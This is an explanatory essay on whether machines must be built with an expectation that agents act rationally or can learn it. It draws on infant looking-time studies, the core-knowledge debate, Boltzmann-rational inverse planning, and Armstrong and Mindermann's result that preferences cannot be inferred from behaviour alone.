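# Whether machines must be built to expect rational agents or can learn this from data

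## What the dispute is about

Well before they can talk, infants expect other agents to have goals and to take efficient routes to them. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal, or even a circle in a cartoon. Researchers in developmental psychology and artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how a machine could acquire this expectation. Some think its designers should build in part of what infants start with. Others think a general learning method will learn it without this built in, if it gets enough data. Some people hold positions in between, and the two sides agree on more than their best-known statements suggest.

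A *rational-agent prior* is the expectation, held before seeing a particular agent act, that the agent has goals and pursues them efficiently. The evidence that infants have this prior goes back to two experiments from the 1990s.

### The reaching hand and the jumping circle

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward repeatedly showed infants a hand reaching for and grasping one of two toys, until they lost interest. She then swapped the toys' positions. The hand then reached either to the new place for the same toy or to the old place for the other toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, even though the arm had followed its usual path. Five-month-olds showed the same tendency, but more weakly. When an inanimate object about the size of the arm touched the toy instead, nine-month-olds did not show the pattern. Infants seem to interpret a reach as directed at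 an object, not at a place or along a path. Psychologists call this *goal attribution*.

The other experiment, reported in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995), used animated shapes instead of people. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle reach a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. Once the infants lost interest, the experimenters removed the rectangle, and the small circle either made the same jump or went straight across. Infants looked longer at the jump. A preference for novelty would have produced the opposite result, since the straight path was new to them. A control group first saw the same jump with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing, and looked about equally long at both endings. Later work by the same group found the effect at nine months. The finding suggests that infants have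 an *efficiency expectation*, meaning that they expect an agent to reach its goal by the available route that takes the least effort.

Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, gives a reason why both experiments matter. Csibra, who worked on the circle study, grants that Woodward's infants linked the hand to the toy rather than the place. But they might only have been telling one end state from another, without understanding that the hand reached *in order to* get the toy. A good way to check whether an action serves a goal is to ask whether anyone would still expect it once the goal no longer requires it. For example, someone who pulls corks to get at wine should stop when every glass is full. Removing the rectangle applies this check to infants, because the jump no longer has a purpose.

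Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, set out the reasoning they think lies behind the result. Their principle of rational action holds that an end state explains an action if, and only if, the action looks like the most justifiable way of reaching it that the physical constraints of the scene allow. An observer can use the principle to infer the route from the goal and the obstacles, the goal from the route and the obstacles, or a hidden obstacle from a detour and a known goal.

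An infant can do all of this by treating the goal and the obstacle as parts of the scene, without supposing that the circle wants or believes anything. *Theory of mind* is the broader ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing goals, preferences and beliefs. It matters when an agent is mistaken. If someone looks for an apple where they left it, unaware that another person has moved it, an observer can make sense of the search only by taking that false belief into account. Gergely and colleagues first described their result as infants taking the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Three years later, Csibra and Gergely preferred the simpler reading, in which infants need not attribute mental states, but admitted that their evidence could not rule out the richer one. So a machine could in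 principle have the rational-agent prior and still lack most of a theory of mind.

### Surprise, priors and inductive bias

Both experiments use the method of *violation of expectation*, which compares surprise at a consistent and an inconsistent outcome. Researchers measure surprise by looking time in infants and by prediction error in computer models, which is the gap between what the model predicted and what happened next. In the best designs, as in the circle study, the outcome that should be surprising looks more like what came before, so an observer that tracks only appearances is surprised by the wrong outcome. The logic is the same for infants and models, so the same videos can test both. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested 11-month-olds and neural networks on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB), a set of grid-world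 videos about agents.

A *prior*, in statistics, is what a reasoner assumes before the evidence at hand comes in. Bayes' rule says how the two combine. For an observer trying to work out what an agent is after, it reads:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior in the narrow sense, the probability of each goal before the observer sees any movement. An observer who thinks hands usually reach for objects, and seldom for bare spots on a table, assigns a higher P(goal) to reaching for an object. P(actions | goal) is how probable the observed movements would be if the agent had that goal. It includes the expectation of efficiency, so it is high for short routes and low for pointless detours. A rational-agent prior covers both terms, since the observer has both expectations before watching the scene.

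*Inductive bias* is the broader term for whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. The infants in the circle study had seen many jumps, which fit both the rule "it jumps on its way to the big circle" and the rule "it takes the shortest open route to the big circle". The two rules predict different behaviour only once the rectangle is gone, and the infants' looking then fit the shortest-route rule, so something had inclined them toward it. In a machine, such a bias could come from an explicit assumption in the program, the wiring of the network, the learning rule, or the network's earlier experience.

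A rational-agent prior can be learned, which is easy to miss because "prior" sounds like "inborn". The definition requires only that the observer hold the expectation before seeing *this* agent act. A system that has watched a thousand agents therefore meets the next one with a prior that no one had to build in.

### The case for starting with structure

Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, is the main source of the view that humans start with structure. In *Core Knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) proposed the *core knowledge* hypothesis, that humans start life with four specialised systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. They rejected the familiar views that the mind is a single all-purpose learning system or a large collection of special-purpose devices. In *What Babies Know*, Spelke (2022) counted at least six core systems. On this account, the systems evolved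 over hundreds of millions of years and humans share them with other animals.

In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) describes a core system for representing agents, which centres on their causal powers, efficiency and goal-directed actions. Like the other core systems, it works from birth, runs automatically and without awareness, and stays in use throughout life. Spelke suggests it may be a generative model that simulates how an agent would act to efficiently bring about something it values.

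This position covers only some of what infants expect of agents. Spelke notes that three-month-olds do not yet expect a reach to be for an object rather than a place, as Woodward found older infants do. On Spelke's reading, they do have the general idea that actions have goals, and they learn a particular actor's goal quickly when they get suitable evidence. In this theory, the expectation of efficiency that Gergely found belongs to the core, while infants have to learn what Woodward found, that human hands usually go after objects.

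Spelke compares children with machines by how much data each needs to learn. Some animal learning is very fast but rigid. A chick, for example, learns to recognise its mother almost at once, but the mechanism it uses is no help in finding the way home. Learning by association is general but slow. In Spelke's view, AI has sped up this slow, general learning, producing machines that beat people at chess and Go by processing more information than anyone could take in over a lifetime. Children learn quickly and flexibly from far less. More capable AI would therefore answer Spelke's criticism only if it also learned from less data.

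Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, applied this line of thought to AI. They distinguish pattern recognition, which finds features that predict a label or a reward, from model building, which explains what a learner sees by working out what caused it. They argue that human learning is mostly model building and begins with "start-up software" that children have early on, made up of intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. To show how intuitive psychology helps, they describe a child watching an expert play an unfamiliar video game. If the child assumes that the figure on the screen is seeking reward and avoiding punishment, the child can work out which objects are good and which are bad from what the figure approaches or dodges. A learner without that assumption has to find this out more slowly.

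Moira Dillon and Brenden Lake, who supervised the BIB study at New York University, made the proposal more specific. They and their co-authors argue that if AI is to become a flexible, commonsense thinker like a human adult, it may need to start, as adults do, with the core abilities of infants. Stojnić and colleagues contrast this with the usual practice in machine learning, where algorithms predict actions such as clicks and likes directly, without representing the goals behind them, and so adapt poorly to new situations.

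### The case for learning it

The opposing tradition is at least as old as AI. Lake and colleagues trace it to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to build a machine that resembles a child's mind and then educate it. Turing compared a young child's mind to a new notebook, with little machinery and mostly empty pages.

In 2017, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Lake and colleagues' article alongside several replies, including *Building machines that learn and think for themselves* by Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. Botvinick and colleagues accepted the article's list of ingredients, including the idea that intelligent systems reason with models of the world, but wanted to add autonomy. They argued that a machine should build its own models with as little hand engineering as possible, because many real-world domains have no ready-made formal model. Both groups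 want machines that understand agents, but they disagree about how much of that understanding people should write.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the study of machines that learn from reward), put the learning side's case more bluntly in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argues that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built in what they knew about the problem, which helped for a while, until general methods that could use more and more computing power overtook them. Sutton concludes that designers should stop building in simple ways of thinking about the contents of the world, such as objects, space and multiple agents, and should instead build in methods that can discover them. On this view, designers should leave out a rational-agent prior. But the argument generalises from a few fields where data or simulated practice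 became plentiful, so it is weaker where evidence is scarce, such as when a machine must work out what one particular person wants from an afternoon's behaviour.

### Positions in between

Shimon Ullman, a vision scientist at the Weizmann Institute (not Tomer Ullman, Lake's co-author), has argued for innate biases much simpler than Spelke's core systems. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, a 2012 paper he wrote with Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman, describes a computer model that learned to recognise hands from unlabelled video. Its only built-in help was a sensitivity to events in which a moving patch of the image touches something stationary and makes it move or change. Hands often do this, so the model could collect examples of them by detecting these events. It then used the moments of contact to learn where people were looking, since people tend to look at what they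 are about to touch. The built-in bias includes no concept of hands, gaze or goals. If the same approach worked for the expectation that agents act efficiently, a designer would need to build in only a bias towards the right data, and the machine could learn the rest.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, thinks children build theories. As Cain describes it in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, they hold hypotheses about what causes what, weigh them against evidence roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, and intervene to test them, for instance by pressing a button to see whether a toy lights up. Gopnik counts this as a form of empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience, because the learning mechanisms are general. But she concedes that children start with some innate theories. Experience soon overwrites these theories, unlike Spelke's core systems, which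 last a lifetime.

Cain points out that the contents of the starting theories are an open question. If the starting theory of agents already includes an expectation that they act efficiently, Gopnik and Spelke describe much the same newborn and disagree about whether later evidence can revise what the newborn assumes.

### Three claims that often run together

People who argue about this often conflate three claims: that infants are born expecting agents to act rationally, that machines need the same expectation, and that engineers must write it in by hand. Any one of them can be true while the others are false.

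One position is that infants innately expect agents to act rationally. Cain describes the two main arguments for innate knowledge in general. The first is that some knowledge appears before a child could plausibly have had the experiences needed to learn it. The second is that learning takes time and can be dangerous, so natural selection would favor innate knowledge of whatever is constant in the world and vital to survival. Woodward instead holds that infants come to understand action through their own experience of acting. Liu and Spelke (2017) describe another alternative, in which infants might start with simpler assumptions, such as that agents heading for a goal face it and move along flat surfaces, and acquire the principles of rational action later.

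Whether infants are born expecting agents to act rationally or learn to expect it tells us little directly about machines. If the expectation is innate, it evolved, and training on a large body of data might also produce it. If infants learn it in a few months, it must be learnable, but they may rely on other biases to learn it that a given network lacks.

Whether machines need the efficiency expectation, that agents pursue goals by efficient routes, depends on what they need it for. Lake and colleagues limit their argument to AI modelled on human thinking and say that it has little bearing on other AI research. If the task is to pass a test of the expectation, the claim is true by definition, because a machine that passes has the expectation as far as its behaviour goes. The claim has content only when it concerns other abilities, such as learning a person's preferences from a few examples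 or predicting what people will do in an unfamiliar place. A system that did those things well, with no detectable bias towards goals and efficient routes, would refute it.

Fewer people believe that engineers must build in an expectation of rational agents than the heated debate suggests. Stojnić and colleagues want machines to have infants' core abilities "whether achieved through learning-driven or engineered approaches". Lake and colleagues say their argument depends on an ability being present early, whether it is innate or learned, and that future networks might either have more structure built in or learn it from related tasks.

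It is easy to mistake evidence about one of these claims for evidence about another. The networks that Stojnić and colleagues trained on thousands of simple examples did not match infants. This is evidence against those designs with that training, but it does not show that only hand-written knowledge will work, and the paper accordingly calls the problem "an open challenge for learning-driven systems". If a network learned the rational-agent prior from raw data, that would show that nobody has to write it in, but it would not count against Spelke's account of infants. Writing the prior in is also difficult, because a program that infers goals by assuming a rational planner first needs labels for which things in the scene are agents and which are objects, and video does not come with them.

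The dispute matters for *value learners*, systems that infer what people want from what they do or say and then act on it. This is because the same behaviour supports different conclusions about what a person wants, depending on how efficiently the system expects that person to act. A system that has no expectation about this may predict familiar behaviour well and still miss the goal behind it. If it expects people to act more efficiently than they do, it will mistake their errors and habits for their wishes.

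## What any observer must assume before behaviour reveals goals

If someone picks tea over coffee nine times out of ten, most people would conclude that they prefer tea. That conclusion assumes that people tend to choose what they like. People rarely notice the assumption because nearly everyone makes it. A machine has to get this assumption from somewhere, and there is a mathematical argument that it cannot learn it from watching behaviour alone.

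### Running a planner backwards

*Inverse planning* means inferring an agent's goals by working out which goals would lead a planner to produce the observed actions. A planner is a procedure that takes a goal and a scene and works out what to do. It supplies the term P(actions | goal) in Bayes' rule. The observer runs the planner on each candidate goal, compares its choices with what the agent did, and gives more weight to goals for which the two match. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes how cognitive scientists have used probabilistic models in this tradition to make numerical predictions of what people will say about another person's goals and beliefs.

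A planner that always chose the best action would be too strict. One misstep by the agent would rule out its true goal for good. Researchers therefore usually assume *Boltzmann rationality*, on which an agent picks better actions with exponentially higher probability:

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a′))

Q(a) is what action a is worth to the agent, including its later consequences, and the sum runs over all available actions. The parameter β (beta) measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at a large β it almost always chooses the best action. The formula also allows β to be negative, in which case the agent favours actions that are worse for it.

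Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists derived the same formula in a different way. The economists assumed that an agent always does what is best for it, but for reasons an observer cannot fully see, so its choices look partly random. If those hidden reasons follow a certain probability distribution, the choices fit the Boltzmann formula exactly. The randomness can therefore represent either the agent's mistakes or the observer's ignorance. The method works on a large scale when the assumption roughly holds. Rawat and Rust cite a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

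The formula also lets an observer learn how much an agent prefers one thing to another. Suppose an agent picks A over B 88% of the time. An observer who assumes only that agents usually pick the better option learns that A is better. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 can work out that A is worth about 2 units more than B, because ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) extends this contrast to an agent that is still learning. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average shortfall against the best strategy shrinks towards zero, watching the agent generally reveals its favourite action in each situation but not how it ranks the rest. With an assumption such as Boltzmann rationality, the observer can estimate all the agent's values, with an error that depends on how often the agent visited each situation. The paper also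 notes that, oddly, an agent would need to know exactly what every action is worth to make mistakes in the proportions the formula predicts.

### Two agents with opposite values

An agent that values A at 3 and B at 1, with β = 1, picks A with probability e³ / (e³ + e¹), which is 0.88. A second agent values A at 1 and B at 3, but has β = −1. It picks A with probability e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³), which is also 0.88. Both agents usually pick A, even though the second would be better served by B.

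| Value of A | Value of B | β | Probability of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.88 |

All four agents behave alike because the probability depends only on β multiplied by the difference in value, and this product is 2 in every row. Watching for longer gives a more exact figure than 0.88 but does not help tell the agents apart. Adding a third option does not help either, because reversing all the values and the sign of β leaves every choice unchanged. The differences between the first three agents are fairly harmless, since all three value A more than B and a machine built to help should bring them A. It should bring the fourth agent B, because that agent values B more.

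Some ambiguity remains even when the observer knows exactly how the agent plans. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a standard result about the *reward function*, the rule that gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent values it. Adding a bonus for entering a place and taking it back when the agent leaves does not change the agent's behaviour. An observer can often resolve this ambiguity by watching the agent in other environments, where entering and leaving work differently, but this does not help with a negative β.

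### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this ambiguity into a general result. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. They assume that the observer already knows the person's *policy*, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so further watching would add nothing. The observer only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

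Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. Their one-line proof is that, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. Using an earlier result, they also show that whatever a machine does on a person's behalf, some reward function that fits all the evidence makes the resulting loss at least half as bad as the worst possible.

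Results like this are common in learning theory, and the usual way around them is Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that an explanation most people would call contrived, such as a planner that ignores its own goals, can be simple in a technical sense. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, and find three absurd pairs of planner and goals with very short programs. In the first, the person wants nothing and carries out the policy by rote. In the second, the person wants only to do exactly what they do. In the third, the person hates everything they do and chooses it for that reason.

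Each of these pairs needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code. No pair that produces the policy can be much shorter, because a program for the pair needs only a little more code to output the policy. The absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest. The two-agent example also generalises, because reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function gives a pair of almost the same length that makes identical predictions but assigns the agent the opposite values. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right pair is a single symbol.

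Preferring programs that also run fast does little to rule out the three pairs. The pair that acts by rote takes about as long to run as the policy itself, and the other two are not ruled out if the planner can read the reward function's code.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair, the one people would recognise as a fair account of someone's wishes and weaknesses, is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible pair has to settle many questions that the policy leaves open. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify how much of each price is bias and how much is taste. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

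### Objections to the theorem

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. If a brain produces behaviour by combining something like goals with something like planning, the shortest program for the behaviour might already contain both, which would make the sensible pair as short as any of the absurd ones. The argument also seems to prove too much. One could describe the universe as an empty starting state plus a law that lists every event in history, yet nobody thinks this stops physicists from using Occam's razor.

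The comparison with physics works only in part, because physicists can test a proposed law by predicting the results of new experiments, whereas every pair that fits a person's policy predicts the same behaviour in every experiment. The problem of the reversed pair also does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were the shortest, the reversed pair would be only a few symbols longer, so a learner that relied on simplicity would have almost no reason to prefer a person's values to their negation.

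In a note on Armstrong's informal version of the argument on the forum LessWrong, Rohin Shah pointed out that the proof is specific to program length. It does not clearly extend to the penalties that machine learning uses to keep models simple, though Shah thought those would probably fail too. A commenter under the same post thought a few obvious constraints would be enough, since someone who uses a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, has given good evidence against most of the absurd reward functions. Armstrong agreed that each absurd candidate is easy to exclude, but replied that a great many remain, and that someone who keeps adding examples until only the right answer is left has in effect specified the answer by hand. They disagreed about how many constraints are needed, and neither had a figure.

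*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that people approximately maximise anything and that a reward function can represent what they value, because human thinking has limited resources, some values are not comparable, and people construct some of their preferences as they go. If that is right, there may be no true pair to recover, but an observer would still need assumptions to decide which parts of someone's behaviour to respect and which to treat as error.

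### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever breaks the tie a *normative assumption*, because it includes a judgement about what counts as rational or desirable and cannot itself come from observing the policy. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for the weakest such assumptions that would work. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This excludes many contrived planners but not the reversed pair, because a person can consistently act against their own goals. They then considered two further assumptions, either of which would help. The observer can assume that the person is close to optimal, which in the two-agent example means that β is positive. Or the observer can know what the person wants in some tasks and use those tasks to learn how the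 person plans. If the second agent in the example turned down free money that it was known to want, the observer would learn that its β is negative.

Shah and colleagues tried both additions on simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But they used a neural network as the planner, and its inaccuracy hurt performance more than learning the bias helped.

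Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoided this problem by not modelling the planner. They trained a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. It scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' test. In a simulated robot task, the demonstrations showed an arm that only gestured towards where an object should go and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the rewards the network inferred covered about 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Three methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. Some of the simulated demonstrators reached for the mirror image of their real goal, which is close to a physical version of a negative β. The network could handle consistent errors of this kind because its training examples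 showed which way to correct them.

Schwarzer and colleagues note that their network has no built-in bias about planning or reward, and they take its success as support for Sutton's view that general methods work best once there is enough data. But someone had to supply the rewards. In the main robot experiments, the researchers knew the rewards for all 1,280 training tasks because they had written the simulator, whereas nobody has a comparable list of rewards for human life.

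An observer could instead rely on what people say about themselves, for example by assuming that when people say they regret something, they really did act against their own wishes. *Normative assumptions*, a post in the same line of work, discusses trusting people's statements more generally and notes that people sometimes lie or mislead. Speech is also behaviour, so treating it as a report on someone's values is a further assumption.

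Looking inside the agent might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his manner that he has the better hand. These are different computations, and someone who could read Alice's thought process as a program could tell them apart. They would first have to know what each part of the program stands for, which is hard to establish in a brain.

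The observer's assumption of rationality does not need to be very strong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that inference assuming perfect rationality goes wrong if that assumption is even slightly false, while the Boltzmann assumption tolerates many kinds of error. Schwarzer and colleagues summarise this work as showing that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can still find the best policy so long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. This requirement is much weaker than Csibra and Gergely's principle of rational action, under which the observer expects the person to take the most justifiable route every time.

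### What the theorem implies for the dispute

The theorem is about recovering what an agent values, not predicting what it will do. The first and last agents in the table generate the same predictions forever, so no test based on looking time or prediction error could show which one an infant or a network is modelling. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a network must assume rationality to pass the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. Any learner needs some inductive bias to generalise from limited data, but for prediction that bias could be about movement, distance or repetition. The theorem applies directly to value learners, which have to distinguish a person seeking an outcome from one failing to avoid it.

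Armstrong and Mindermann also conclude that people must share priors beyond simplicity "that are not learned from observations", since they often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes. This does not show that the priors are innate, because "observations" in their framework means watching someone's behaviour from outside. A child also has its own wants and can tell when its own actions succeed, so it has cases where it knows both the goal and the behaviour. Shah and colleagues found this kind of help sufficient. If the child then assumes that other people are like itself, it can tell seeking from avoiding without being born with a principle of rational action. This is close to Woodward's view that infants learn to understand action by acting. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, recommends a similar starting point for machines, which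 would use their own thinking to simulate others until they have evidence about them.

### Where a prior can come from

The most direct way to give a machine this assumption is to build it in. A programmer writing an inverse planner can do so in one line of code by restricting β to positive numbers, which makes the planner treat agents as more likely to choose actions that better serve their goals.

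Evolution could settle it too, because natural selection acts on what an animal does with its conclusions. Suppose a young animal saw its elders eating a certain berry and concluded that they were trying to avoid it and failing. The animal would predict their behaviour well but miss out on the food. Over many generations, selection would favour animals that read approach as a sign of value.

A learner can also acquire a prior during its own lifetime through *hierarchical Bayesian learning*, in which it infers general principles and particular facts at the same time. It can become confident of the general principles first. For example, suppose an observer watches 100 agents, each of which reaches twice for one of two objects. One theory is that agents have no lasting goals and reach at random. The other is that each agent has a favourite, which differs from agent to agent, and reaches for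 it 80% of the time. The second theory predicts that 68 of the agents will reach for the same object twice (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), and the first predicts 50. If 68 do so, an observer who started with even odds should favour lasting goals by about 750 to 1. But the observer still can't tell which object the other 32 agents prefer, and its best guess will be wrong for about one in seventeen of the 68. It learns the principle sooner because all 100 agents provide evidence about it, whereas only two reaches provide evidence about any one agent's favourite.

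Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, call this the "blessing of abstraction". Their simulated learner watched events in 50 small systems of four variables each. It had to work out what caused what in each system and which general theory of causation held across all of them, out of 691 possible theories built from up to five of eleven candidate laws. In most runs the learner found the correct theory with fewer than 30 observations per system, often before it had worked out the individual systems. It soon learned those systems almost as well as a learner that had the right theory from the start. If infants learn in a similar way, the early appearance of an abstract expectation is weaker evidence that it is innate than it first seems. *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships* found evidence that people learn this way, choosing experiments partly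 to discover general principles they can reuse on later problems.

This approach has limits. Goodman and colleagues' learner selected a theory from a space that already contained the right one, and one observable feature of the variables perfectly identified outside interventions. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, accept that some constraints on what a learner considers must be innate, and use hierarchical models to explain how it acquires the rest. Goodman and colleagues suggest a "minimal nativism", in which a powerful general learner starts with a few simple detectors, perhaps including one that picks out agents. Chandra and colleagues propose how the space of theories might grow. They treat a theory of mind as a small programming language with terms such as "knows" and "wants", which a child extends when coming to understand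 false beliefs.

Even an ideal hierarchical learner could not tell from behaviour alone whether agents reach for what they like or what they dislike, because a hundred agents of either kind would produce the same data. The learner can find out that agents have lasting targets and take short routes to them, but it needs another kind of evidence to learn that they want those targets.

*Meta-learning* trains a system on many related tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies this to inferring goals. Its algorithm searches for a starting reward function that can be adapted to a new task with a few demonstrations. In this way, the system learns what people are likely to want, P(goal) in Bayes' rule. It does not learn P(actions | goal), because the method assumes that the demonstrator is noisily rational. The designers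 still supplied the expectation of efficiency, so this is only a partial example of a learned rational-agent prior.

### Learning the prior from what people say about each other

Text is another source, because people often write sentences that pair an action with a goal, such as "she ran because she wanted to catch the bus". A network trained to predict text has to learn which goals people attribute to which actions. This resembles the training of Schwarzer and colleagues' network, but with human opinions in place of known rewards. These opinions also help to choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well, since people usually explain running towards a bus as an attempt to catch it and rarely as a failed attempt to miss it.

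Logically, this only moves the assumption from the program into the data. The network learned the connection between behaviour and goals from writers who already had it, not from behaviour itself, and those writers must have got it from evolution, their own experience of acting, or other people. This also counts against the strongest version of the learning view, Sutton's hope that general methods will discover such things for themselves, because copying an idea from people who already hold it is a lesser achievement than discovering it.

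But the objection does not show that engineers have to write the prior in. The text already supplies the assumption, so they do not need to know what it is, put it into mathematics or decide how far people depart from it. Those tasks would otherwise be most of their work.

Moving the assumption into the data affects how far one can trust it. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough examples, their method makes the best inferences the behaviour allows, but only if the examples contain the true rewards and the new behaviour is of the same kind as in the examples. Text may not meet either condition. A network trained on people's attributions will learn what people would say someone wants. Where people tend to misjudge, more text will only make the network more confident in the same mistake. People's judgements also vary from place to place, so a network's prior will depend on whose writing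 it learned from. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour.

Silent video contains no attributions of goals. A network trained on video alone could learn that agents take short routes, as a fact about how some things move, and so pass a violation-of-expectation test. But it could not learn from the video whether the agents value the places they end up.

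## Evidence from infants and newborn animals

A human infant might get its rational-agent prior from evolution, from its own attempts to act, or from watching other people. To tell these sources apart, psychologists test infants before they have had the experience in question. Reaching suits this purpose because infants can watch other people reach for objects and pick them up before they start doing so themselves, at about four to five months. A three-month-old who tries to grasp a toy will at best knock it away.

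### A few minutes with sticky mittens

Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) gave three-month-olds mittens covered in Velcro, so that toys stuck to the mittens when the infants swiped at them. One group played with the mittens and then watched a person grasp similar toys, as in Woodward's original experiment. The other group watched first and played afterwards. The infants who played first were sensitive to which toy the person was after, as older infants are, but those who watched first were not. Infants who touched the toys more during play were also more sensitive to the person's goal.

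This suggests that infants learn to understand reaching by doing it. In a follow-up, Gerson and Woodward (2014) compared 30 infants who wore the mittens with 30 who only watched someone else handle the toys. Wearing the mittens had an effect that watching did not have.

Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013) used sticky mittens to test whether three-month-olds expect people to act efficiently, with 112 infants in five groups. Trained infants picked up objects with the mittens and then watched a person in a mitten reach over a barrier for a ball. Once the barrier was gone, they looked longer if the person's hand still moved in an arc than if it went straight to the ball. Infants whose mittens did not stick, or who had no practice, looked for about the same time at both reaches.

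The practice had involved no barriers or detours, so it is unlikely to have taught the infants that people avoid detours. Skerry and colleagues concluded that infants already assume efficient action and apply the assumption once they can identify a person's goal. In terms of Bayes' rule, the mittens helped the infants with P(goal), and they already had some version of P(actions | goal).

### Three-month-olds with no practice

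If Skerry and colleagues are right, infants who have never worn the mittens should also notice an inefficient reach, as long as the goal is obvious enough. *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants* (Liu, Brooks and Spelke, 2019) tested this on 152 infants aged 91 to 122 days. The infants watched films of a woman reaching over a barrier for a ball until they lost interest. The barrier was then removed, and the woman alternated between reaching in the same arc as before and reaching straight across the table. In some films she lifted the ball, while in others she only touched it, and it lit up and made a soft sound.

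| What the infants saw | Infants | Seconds looking at the arc | Seconds looking at the straight reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloved hand lifts the ball | 20 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Bare hand lifts the ball | 20 | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| Touch lights up the ball | 20 | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| Touch lights up the ball, but the barrier was never in the way | 20 | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| Ball lights up late and without contact | 20 | 15.3 | 16.4 |
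| Repeat: touch lights up the ball | 26 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Repeat: ball lights up late and without contact | 26 | 11.4 | 12.9 |

The gloved lift made no reliable difference, and the bare-handed lift made a small one that barely reached statistical significance. When a touch lit up the ball, infants looked clearly longer at the needless arc. They were not simply drawn to arcs, because infants who had seen the same movements with the barrier behind the ball looked slightly longer at the straight reach.

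For the films without contact, Liu and colleagues stopped the hand two centimetres above the ball and delayed the light by half a second. Older infants and adults do not see cause and effect in such an event, and the three-month-olds no longer distinguished the two reaches. The preregistered replication gave the same pattern. The researchers suggest that young infants find lifting hard to interpret because they cannot see the force of the grip or the weight of the ball. It is easier to see what a touch achieves when it lights up the ball.

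An anonymous reviewer proposed a more modest reading of the study, which Liu and colleagues accept as possible. The infants may have noticed that something was missing from the hand's usual path, without expecting the hand to take a shorter one. The films also don't show whether three-month-olds compare degrees of effort. The evidence is better for older infants. Liu and Spelke found that six-month-olds expect an agent to take the least curved path available around an obstacle. By ten months, infants who see an agent make more effort for one object than for another infer that the agent values the first object more.

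### Reaching for an object or for a place

Three-month-olds fail Woodward's original test even when the toys light up. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, showed 20 infants a person who always reached for the same toy in the same place. After the toys changed places, the infants looked for an average of 22 seconds whether the person reached for the same toy as before or the other one.

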